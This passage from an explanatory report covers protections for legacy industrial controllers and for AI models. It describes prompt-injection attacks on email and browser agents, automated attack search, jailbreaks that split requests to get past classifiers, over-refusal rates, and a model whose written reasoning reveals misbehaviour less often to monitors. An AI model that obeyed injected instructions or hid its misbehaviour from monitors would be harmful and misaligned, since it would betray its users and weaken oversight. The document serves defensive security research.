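| Load a new program, and everything else | Block |

Help Net Security calls this approach "wrapping" the old protocol, as opposed to replacing the equipment. Its great advantage is that the owner can test it completely. The 256 possible command codes and 65,536 possible values make about 16.8 million messages, and a tester sending 1,000 a second can try them all in under five hours. If reading, starting and stopping are valid only with a value of zero, exactly 35 messages should get through.

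The gateway also restores much of the controller's old evidence. Suppose the controller has received a message every four seconds for 25 years, about 200 million in all, without mishandling one. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on that traffic is at most 1.5 in 100 million. Without the gateway, an attacker could send a message that had never occurred before, and the bound would be useless. With it, the attacker has only 35 messages to choose from. If the rarest of these made up one in 10,000 of the old messages, the attacker can raise the bound by a factor of 10,000 at most, to 1.5 in 10,000. (The calculation assumes that the logs are complete and that earlier messages don't affect how the controller handles later ones.)

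This bound covers only malfunctions. An attacker who takes over the operators' station can send permitted commands, which the controller will carry out correctly. The owner therefore has to choose a limit, here 40, at which the water stays safe to drink even if the pump runs at that rate all night. Some sequences of permitted messages could also wear out the pump by starting and stopping it repeatedly. There are about 2.8 quadrillion possible sequences of ten such messages, far too many to test, but the limit on starts prevents this wear without anyone having to list them.

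The gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it. Someone who connects a laptop on the controller's side can send any message, so the owner also needs a locked cabinet. If the gateway breaks down, the operators can't stop the pump remotely, so the pump needs a stop button with its own wiring.

### Security certificates and insecure designs

An owner who prefers to buy equipment that already has a security certificate has some reason for caution. *OT:ICEFALL*, published in June 2022 by the security company Forescout, described 56 vulnerabilities that resulted from insecure design practices at several manufacturers. CISA (2022) lists four main categories: insecure engineering protocols, weak cryptography or broken authentication, insecure firmware updates, and built-in functions that allow outsiders to run code. Nine of the vulnerabilities involved protocols with no authentication.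 Forescout later raised the total to 61, across 13 manufacturers.

Seventy-four percent of the affected product families held some form of security certificate. Forescout blames this partly on the limited scope of the evaluations. For example, a test may check whether a controller keeps running when it receives malformed messages, but not whether it rejects well-formed commands from an unauthorized person. Forescout also argued that manufacturers could have found most of the problems fairly quickly by examining the products in depth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal 56 OT Bugs in "Icefall" Report*.

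The researchers started from products with flaws, so the 74% does not measure what share of certified products have them. Certified products may still be better than uncertified ones. But the study does show that an owner can't fill in step 4 of the retrofit from the certificate alone. Searching the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities isn't enough either, because many insecure-by-design problems never receive an entry there.

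### The Polish energy attacks of December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, says in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the attackers used default passwords to damage controllers at the farms. Some controllers could check that new firmware was genuine, but none of the owners had switched the check on. Even if they had, a flaw in the check might have let the attackers bypass it.

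The grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that even the loss of all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

The attack did more harm at a smaller heat and power plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attackers came in from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the grid operator managed and the plant trusted. They stopped several controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Operators reloaded the controllers from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

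In IEC 62443 terms, the private network was a conduit that nobody had controlled properly. The grid operator had set strict rules for the messages its systems exchanged with the wind farm, but no rules for managing the router that carried them. CERT Polska recommends that plants treat such a network as untrusted. If a plant can't check the network's configuration, it should trust the network no more than the internet.

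Maintenance was under way that morning, so the plant's staff first blamed a contractor's mistake. The Saudi engineers had made a similar misdiagnosis in June 2017.

The Polish attacks are better evidence of the risks of bad configuration than of the risks of old equipment. The attackers stopped current Siemens controllers as well as an older model, and changing the default passwords would have cost almost nothing. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, US agencies pointed out that the problem of default passwords is not limited to particular vendors.

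### When the attacker is already inside

Critics can object that the outer barriers in this kind of retrofit tend to fail together. A second firewall may not help if the same stolen password opens both. Once an attacker is inside a zone, every controller there that accepts any well-formed command is exposed.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a chemical reactor's ordinary controls fail and let the pressure rise once in 10 years. The operators miss the alarm one time in 10, the safety controller fails one time in 1,000 and the relief valve fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the reactor bursts about once in 10 million years. An attacker who controls the ordinary controls, the operators' screens and the safety controller can raise the pressure, hide the alarm and prevent the shutdown. Only the relief valve can then stop the reactor from bursting,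 and it will fail in about one such attack in 100.

The usual answer is to include protections that no network message can change. Jeffries and colleagues recommend pressure relief valves, dikes to contain spills, and safety logic built from relays. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, discussing the Triton malware, also notes that mechanical safety systems limit the damage an attacker can do through a controller. A spring-loaded valve opens at a set pressure whether a fault or an attacker caused the rise, so its test records remain useful when the threat is an attack.

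This answer is convincing for the harms that the physical protection covers. But engineers size a relief valve for the situations in their hazard analysis, and an attacker who controls several parts of a process may create a situation they never considered. They have to redo that analysis before they can rely on the valve's 1 in 100 figure. Many harms also have no mechanical limit. A valve can't prevent an attacker from stopping production, and the Saudi plant lost about two weeks of production to the safe response itself.

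The Polish attacks give mixed evidence on whether inner barriers work. At the large heat and power plant, the attackers had obtained privileged accounts, but security software on the plant's computers blocked their data-destroying malware. Inside the smaller plant, they failed to get into the firewall but stopped the controllers anyway. Inner barriers can evidently hold after outer ones fail, provided they don't depend on the same passwords or connections. According to GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity for Operational Technology Networks*, the guidance that CISA and its British counterpart published in January 2026 covers limiting the effects of a compromise and planning how to isolate a plant, as well as hardening its boundary.

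### Command sets and free text

Like the waterworks, the owner of an AI model that is too expensive to retrain can put protections around it. The gateway in the example worked because someone could list every possible message and decide which ones to allow. Nobody can do this for text, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words.

Text is hard to filter because there are so many possible texts, and also because the same text can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. The gateway can reject a dosing rate of 90 without knowing who asked for it or why. But "Please send the salary file to Anna" may be a routine request or an attack, depending on who Anna is and who wrote the message. A filter has to interpret the text to tell the difference, and an attacker can then try to mislead the filter too.

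The industrial method carries over better to a model's actions. The email assistant can take only four kinds of action, and filters and permission systems can check them much as the gateway checks a dosing rate. For example, a gateway could let the assistant send mail only to listed addresses and delete at most 20 messages an hour. The company could test both rules thoroughly, but neither would stop the assistant from sending the wrong document to someone on the list.

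## Retraining a deployed model on attacks

The owner of an AI model can often change it, unlike the owner of the waterworks, who could not change the old controller. Adversarial fine-tuning means training an existing model further on attacks so that it resists them. For example, the supplier of the email assistant could collect messages that hijack it and work out how it should have responded to each. The supplier could then adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model responds that way.

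### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a model's average error on a set of examples as small as possible. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) adapts this to a model under attack. The first step is to specify precisely which attacks the model should resist. Training then looks for the weights θ that achieve:

minimum over θ of E [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

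Here x is an ordinary input and y is the correct response to it. The attacker changes the input by δ, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, which gets larger as the model's response gets worse. E is the expected value, which in practice is the average over the training examples.

Training alternates between the two parts of the formula. The inner part keeps the weights fixed and searches S for the change that gives the highest loss. The outer part keeps that change fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Suppose a message has a loss of 0.1 in its original form and losses of 0.3 and 4.0 in two altered forms. Ordinary training would use the 0.1, whereas adversarial training uses the 4.0. After the update, the loss on the second altered form might fall to 0.2 while the loss on the first rises to 2.5, so the search has to start again.

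The set S defines mathematically which changes the threat model allows an attacker to make. For an image classifier, S often contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount. Holding a printed picture of a car in front of the camera is a change outside S, so the training gives no assurance against it. The threat model also covers the attacker's aims, which determine which responses should get a high loss, and the attacker's knowledge and effort, which determine how thoroughly the training should search S.

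For a large model, nobody can search S completely, so the worst change found may do far less harm than the true worst. A low loss at the end of training may therefore mean that the model is robust, or only that the search was weak. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

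### Searching for attacks on a language model

An attacker can change an image in tiny steps and check whether each one helps, but text can't be changed this way because there is nothing halfway between two words. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to search for attacks on text. A developer can train a second language model to attack the first using reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacker for each success. Asking an existing model to propose attacks and refine them from feedback takes less computation. The third method uses the target model's gradients, which show how each part of the input affects the loss, but even the fastest gradient-based methods take about a minute of processor time per example.

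Another approach changes the numbers that a language model computes from its input. The model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, then computes further lists, called activations, at each layer. These numbers can vary smoothly, so δ can be a small change to them and S can contain every change below a chosen size. Training can search this set much faster than a set of texts, but the set fits the threat model less well. It includes changes that no real text could produce, and it may leave out changes that an unusual text does produce.

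Results with this approach are mixed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which robustness to altered embeddings carried over to text attacks. Chen and colleagues did not find altering embeddings effective against prompt injection. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that training on activations made jailbreaks and prompt injections less successful against open-weight reasoning models.

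### Google DeepMind's work on Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini, Google's family of models, on text attacks. In their threat model, the attacker wants private information, such as a passport number, from a user's conversation with Gemini. The attacker can send the user an email or a calendar invitation, but can't control the user's request and doesn't know the private information. The attack succeeds if Gemini reads the attacker's text and then calls a function that sends the correct information to the attacker.

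The team built an automated loop that writes an attack, inserts it into a batch of invented conversations, measures how close Gemini comes to sending the information, and revises the attack. It ran the loop with three search methods. In TAP, a language model writes many variations and the search keeps the most promising ones. In Actor-Critic, one model writes attacks and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make success more likely. A real attacker has to write the message without seeing the conversation, so the team scored each attack on 500 conversations that the search had not used. A highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to make.

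To retrain the model, the team first generated a wide range of conversations involving different tools, then used the loop to produce thousands of successful attacks on them. To get an example of the correct response to each attack, it added a warning about private data to Gemini's instructions, collected the responses in which the attack failed, and filtered out any that still obeyed the attacker. The team then trained Gemini on the remaining responses and also used some reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar, so the team could use the calendar to test whether the resistance carried over to a new tool.

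The team reran the whole attack loop on the retrained model, Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of the best attack each method found for each model.

| Tool and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
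| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

After retraining, the average of the six attack success rates fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best method, and on the calendar that method still worked almost every time. Finding that attack also took fewer queries on the retrained model (2,160) than on the old one (4,320).

On 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% against Gemini 2.0 to 18% against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues point out that this result alone would have misled them into thinking Gemini 2.5 was much more resistant to attacks than it was.

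The table doesn't isolate the effect of the retraining, because Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0. The team thinks the extra capability probably made attacks in plain language more effective, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. If so, the retraining helped more than the table shows. The tests were also fairly narrow, since each attack was meant to trigger one extra function call and the team used the same search methods for training and testing.

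### The Atlas browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes similar work on a deployed product. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. The attacking model could try an attack in a simulator before settling on it. The simulator returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker had an advantage over outside attackers.

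In one demonstration, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to write a resignation letter. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter to the user's chief executive.

OpenAI trained new versions of the agent against its attacker, concentrating on attacks that still worked. In December 2025 it announced that every Atlas user had received the resulting model and that it had also strengthened the safeguards around the model. This account is evidence that OpenAI looks for attacks and responds to them, but because OpenAI published no attack success rates, an assessor can't tell from it how much harder the agent has become to hijack. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

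### Results for 2026 models

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an automated attacker it announced in July 2026, alongside the models it attacked. GPT-Red received a reward for each valid failure it caused. The defending models received a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they gained nothing by refusing everything. An early version of GPT-Red found a family of attacks that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. The same attacks work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that involve images or unfold over several turns.

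OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, which use GPT-Red, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its public contests, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, only about a threefold reduction. The two tests count attempts differently, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the factors are not strictly comparable. But we would expect a larger gain on the internal test if the model had partly learned to resist GPT-Red in particular.

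In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also reported that the biggest improvements in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, and the success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the 3/n rule would put the success rate for similar scenarios and attackers below about 2.3%. These figures compare one complete model with another, so they don't show how much of the gain came from training on attacks.

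A newer model is not always more robust. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time on both Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.8 without safeguards resisted prompt injection less well than Opus 4.7. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives attack success rates of 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which are less capable than Sol but did slightly better.

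A single model's robustness can also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%.

### The old approval and the new weights

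Once the supplier retrains the assistant, the email company's 20,000 clean results apply only to the old version. With ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes use change impact analysis to show that a change to one module can't affect another. This is much harder with a neural network, because most of the weights usually contribute to every response. Chen and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained small sets of additional ones, but these also affect every response.

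Ideally, the retrained model would respond to ordinary messages exactly as the original does, and to a message containing an attack exactly as the original would if someone removed the attack. If the new email assistant met the first condition perfectly, the company could keep its old trial results. But the training method only approximates this ideal, and only on the examples used in training.

The company therefore has to repeat the trial, but this costs less than the first time because it can feed the 20,000 recorded messages to the new version automatically. If the new version handles them all without harm, the company can again claim a failure rate below 1.5 in 10,000 on ordinary mail. If the new version takes three harmful actions, the 95% upper bound would be about 3.9 in 10,000.

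This calculation is valid only if the supplier has not used the recorded messages to train the new version or to choose between candidates. If the supplier trained the model on the three messages it failed and ran the trial again, a clean result would show that the model can handle three messages it was trained on, and the company would need new mail to get a fair estimate. Also, if the new version replies differently to the first message in a recorded thread, the later messages no longer fit, because people wrote them in answer to the old version.

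### Side effects of retraining

The most obvious worry is that a model will get worse at its ordinary work. Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which adversarial training caused a small but noticeable loss of performance, though they saw none in Gemini. Their main published evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. This is rather weak evidence because it doesn't compare the model with an otherwise identical one not trained on attacks.

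Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3.6-27B, a model with openly available weights, before and after retraining it on attacks. Its average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions went from 88.9% to 89.1%, while its score on school mathematics fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. They also gave it 60 agent tasks in which the material the agent reads should change what it does next. This matters for an email assistant, because a model that has learned to distrust email might ignore a colleague's legitimate request for the minutes of a meeting. The model scored 71.7% on these tasks both before and after retraining, although a change of a few points could easily go unnoticed with only 60 tasks.

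Tests like these can show that a model is still useful, but they are too coarse to show that an earlier safety claim still holds. If the email assistant went from handling 99.99% of messages safely to 99.9%, it would take ten times as many harmful actions, but a test with 1,000 questions would probably not detect the change.

Another possible side effect is over-refusal, in which a model turns down legitimate requests. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts. When OpenAI announced GPT-Red, it also said the training had not affected ordinary capabilities or over-refusal, but gave no figures.

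Behaviour with no obvious connection to attacks can also change between versions. Claude Mythos 5 set a record on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, but Anthropic reported that some of the model's responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the instructions its chat application gives the model. GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal misbehaviour there.

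There is no good evidence that training on attacks caused either change, since both models differed from their predecessors in many other ways. The owner of a safety case has to deal with the change whatever its cause. If the case relies on a monitor catching harmful plans by reading the model's reasoning, somebody has to test whether the monitor still does so for the new version.

### Removing a weakness or blocking known attacks

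Researchers disagree about what a model learns from this training. It may learn the general rule that text in an email is information, not an order from the user. Or it may only learn to recognise attacks like those in its training data, in which case an attacker only needs to find a different kind of attack.

Results for an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, also support the narrower interpretation. Its developers trained models on simple attacks built from fixed templates. In tests by Chen and colleagues on Qwen3.6-27B, such fixed attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time, while three methods that adapt their attacks to the model succeeded between 90.1% and 94.0% of the time. The gap between old and new attacks on Gemini supports the same interpretation. Shi and colleagues accept that training may give some protection against unknown attacks, but call the amount "unquantifiable".

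The results of Chen and colleagues' own method are the best evidence for the broader interpretation. They trained the model only on simple written tasks with no agents, and generated the training attacks with an automated search that made up to 240 attempts per example. They tested the model on agent tasks, using an attack from a study that had broken many defences. With 800 attempts per task, the attacker succeeded on 81.3% of tasks with the original model, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with the new method.

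A model that only spotted changes of subject would do badly when the attacker's instruction is close to the user's request. In one test, the user asks for a medical diagnosis and the injected text asks for a plausible but wrong one. Across 481 cases with this kind of similarity, the attack success rate fell from 58.8% for the original model to 12.3% for the retrained one. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models when the attackers were quite different from those it had trained against.

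Some of this evidence is less independent than it looks. The attack that made 800 attempts was new to the model, but it uses a language model to propose and refine text, as the search used in training does. A method less similar to that search, which trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, did even worse against the new model, succeeding 1.8% of the time, but it had only ten attempts per example.

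We can compare the two interpretations by looking at the attacker's effort. If retraining only blocks known attacks, an attacker who adapts should succeed about as often as before for about the same effort. That is roughly what happened with TAP on Gemini's calendar, but in Chen and colleagues' tests, 800 attempts per task achieved far less than before. Training on strong and varied attacks therefore seems to reduce the underlying weakness, though nobody has shown that it removes it. A success rate of 8.8% would still be alarming in an assistant with access to salary files.

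### Claims and tests for a retrained model

Any claim an assessor makes about a retrained model has to be limited to a specific version, kind of input, attacker and number of attempts. For example, the 8.8% figure comes from seven successes in 80 tasks, so the assessor could claim with 95% confidence that this attacker, with 800 attempts per task, would succeed on no more than about 16% of similar tasks. The claim wouldn't cover a different attacker, or the same attacker with 8,000 attempts per task.

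The assessor also needs regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. A retrained email assistant would need at least these:

| Claim about the new version | Test |
| --- | --- |
| It handles ordinary staff mail safely | Repeat the original trial with messages kept out of training |
| It still does its job | Send legitimate requests that look like attacks |
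| Old attacks rarely work | Repeat every attack that beat an earlier version, several times each |
| New attacks rarely work | Make attacks for the new weights, including some by methods not used in training |
| Staff can still stop it | Check whether they notice harmful actions by the new version |

Testers should keep the old attacks even after the model has learned to resist them, because a later round of training could undo the improvement. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods for this reason. Old attacks can't replace new ones, as the Gemini results showed.

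The email company may not control when its supplier retrains the model. If the supplier updates every customer at once, as OpenAI did with Atlas, the company could be using a version it has never tested. It could ask for a contract that lets it keep the old version until it finishes testing the new one, but meanwhile it would remain exposed to the attacks that prompted the update. A reasonable compromise is to test the new version on the recorded mail and the old attacks first, which might take a day, and to restrict what it can do until the slower tests are done.

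## Protections placed around an unchanged model

An owner can also leave a model's weights unchanged and add protection outside it, as the waterworks did when it put a gateway in front of its old controller. Retraining made the email company's 20,000 clean results out of date, because they described the old weights. If the weights stay the same, earlier tests of the model alone remain valid, but tests of the whole assistant may not, because the assistant now includes the protection. The design that gives the most protection against hidden instructions in email also leaves the fewest earlier test results valid.

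### A proof based on random noise

Adversarial training searches for the most damaging change to an input, but the search may miss it. For image classifiers, a mathematical certificate can guarantee that no change up to a stated size will alter the prediction. Randomized smoothing provides such certificates for networks of any size, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change it can withstand.

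The owner makes many copies of each photograph that arrives and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the owner takes the most common answer. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer. If p is above one half, no change to the photograph smaller than this radius can alter the result:

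R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

In the proof, an attacker who moves the photograph by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most copies still get the old answer. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case for a known p, a classifier whose wrong answers all lie in the direction of the attacker's change. For this classifier, the share of copies with the original answer falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a change of size 1 could reduce that share from 99%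 to 63%, still a majority, and a change of size 1.16 could reduce it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the owner estimates it by sampling. If 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, by the 3/n rule we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of copies would get a different one, which gives p = 0.99. The rule failed for the email company because an attacker could change the distribution of messages, but it works here because the owner generates the noise and the attacker cannot influence it.

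The number of copies needed grows quickly with the radius. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 3 would take about 3 billion copies in agreement. The owner could use more noise instead, but noise also hides the photograph's contents. On ImageNet, the classifier that did best at radius 3 labelled only 44% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of photographs it labelled correctly with a radius of at least 3, was 12%.

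### Certificates for classifiers already in use

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, but a classifier already in service has usually had no such training and does badly on noise. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) left the classifier unchanged and put a second network, a denoiser, in front of it to remove most of the noise from each copy. They trained the denoiser so that the classifier would label the denoised images as it had labelled the originals. They also tried this on image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai that they could only query, so even a customer who rents a model could add the protection.

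In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a single step of a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser, without training anything. Diffusion models are networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. The table gives results on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

| Smoothed classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
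| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 67% | 49% |
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary classifier with a denoiser, query access only (Salman and colleagues) | 56% | 31% |
| The same with full access to the classifier | 60% | 33% |
| Ready-made classifier and diffusion model (Carlini and colleagues) | 82.8% | 71.1% |

Some of the improvement in the last row probably comes from a better classifier, since Carlini and colleagues used a much newer one. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) extends the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with written labels, without using any training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the remaining differences between denoised images and the clean images the classifier was trained on.

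The amount of computation required is a serious limitation. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies for each ImageNet certificate and reported a delay of 1.5 seconds per image on one graphics processor, in batches of 32. Even on the most favourable reading of those figures, a certificate takes several minutes. An owner can compute certificates for test images in advance, but not for every frame from a moving vehicle's camera.

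The certified changes are also small. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of size 1 could alter a thousand pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and shifts every colour value by half its range makes a change of about 43. The certificate therefore gives no protection against stickers, or against the printed picture of a car that confused the research vehicle.

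### Distance and meaning

A distance bound is even less useful against prompt injection. It relies on comparing an altered input with the original, but when an attacker writes a new email to the assistant, there is no original. If the attacker instead inserts a paragraph into a genuine message, the change is large by any distance measure.

We could turn text into numbers and certify a radius around each message, but messages that are close together can have very different meanings. "Pay Anna 100 euros" and "Pay Anna 900 euros" differ by one digit, and an assistant should not treat them alike. The majority vote is also awkward to apply because an assistant doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, so a hundred noisy copies of one message might produce a hundred differently worded replies.

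### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

The owner of a language model can add separate classifiers that check its inputs and outputs and block anything that looks harmful. Anthropic built such a system to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attacker in that case is the user, whereas the email assistant's user is honest and the attacker is someone who writes to them.

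*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained the first version of these classifiers. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model produce a large number of examples of each. It then disguised many of them with translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaking methods, and trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. If Anthropic identifies a new danger, it can extend the list and train new classifiers without changing the model.

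To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. The company offered up to $15,000 for one. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more searching. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

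That prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to less than 5%. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, so an assessor can't cite them together with the later version's small increase in refusals as if they described one system.

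*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design in further testing. Attackers either split a request into pieces that looked harmless or got answers that made sense only with the question, which the output classifier did not see. Such disguises can make the answers worse. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% under one of these attacks and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce answer quality less.

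Anthropic's new classifiers evaluate the question and the answer together. To save computing, the final system first uses a probe, a very small classifier that takes the protected model's internal activations as input while the model writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the usual detail.

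| System | Added computing, relative to the first row | Serious breaches per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

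The saving in computing is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. For the system in the last row, testers found one breach in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours of work. If that system were as easy to breach as the one in the first row, and the attempts were independent, testers would find at most one breach about 12% of the time.

The results also depend on who is attacking. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak that made the system in the third row answer in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

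Classifiers suit this threat fairly well, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. They suit the email assistant less well, because a routine request and an attack may use identical words. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that tests using a fixed set of attacks often greatly overestimate how well defences work, so filters against prompt injection may be weaker than their test results suggest.

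### Updating classifiers after an attack

If some attacks will get through, the owner can try to limit how long each one keeps working. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six kinds of jailbreak on three language models. It assumed that the owner would notice a successful attack afterwards, and gave the defence one example of each kind. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, which the team used to train an input classifier.

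The retrained classifier reduced the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than 240-fold, and that of unseen variants more than 15-fold. Ordinary users saw very few extra refusals. Most of the benefit came from the generated variations. After the update, the average attack success rate was about 1.3% with them and 12% without them.

A 15-fold reduction in success rate can still leave a persistent attacker with good odds. Suppose variants of an attack worked 60% of the time before the update and 4% afterwards. Someone who tried 50 independent variants would have about an 87% chance of at least one success.

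Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response works best when each failure does little harm and an attacker needs many successful exchanges. Designing a weapon probably takes a long series of answers, so the owner may be able to interrupt it. Losing the salary file takes only one successful email. The company can train a better classifier the next day if someone notices the loss, but that won't get the file back.

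### Limits on what hidden instructions can do

The email company could instead accept that attackers will sometimes mislead the model, and limit the harm when they do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known design of this type. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an improvement on a scheme Willison proposed in 2023. An ordinary assistant receives the user's request and the contents of an email as one stretch of text, and can't reliably follow the request while treating the email only as information. CaMeL divides the work between a planner model, which receives the user's request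 but never the email, and a reader model, which receives the email but can't use any tools. A conventional software interpreter carries out the plan.

The interpreter also attaches tags, called capabilities, to every piece of data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of policies.

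Suppose an employee tells the assistant, "Send the meeting agenda to the address in the caterer's latest email." An attacker wrote that email in the caterer's name, listed the attacker's address as the contact, and hid an instruction in it to send the salary file there too.

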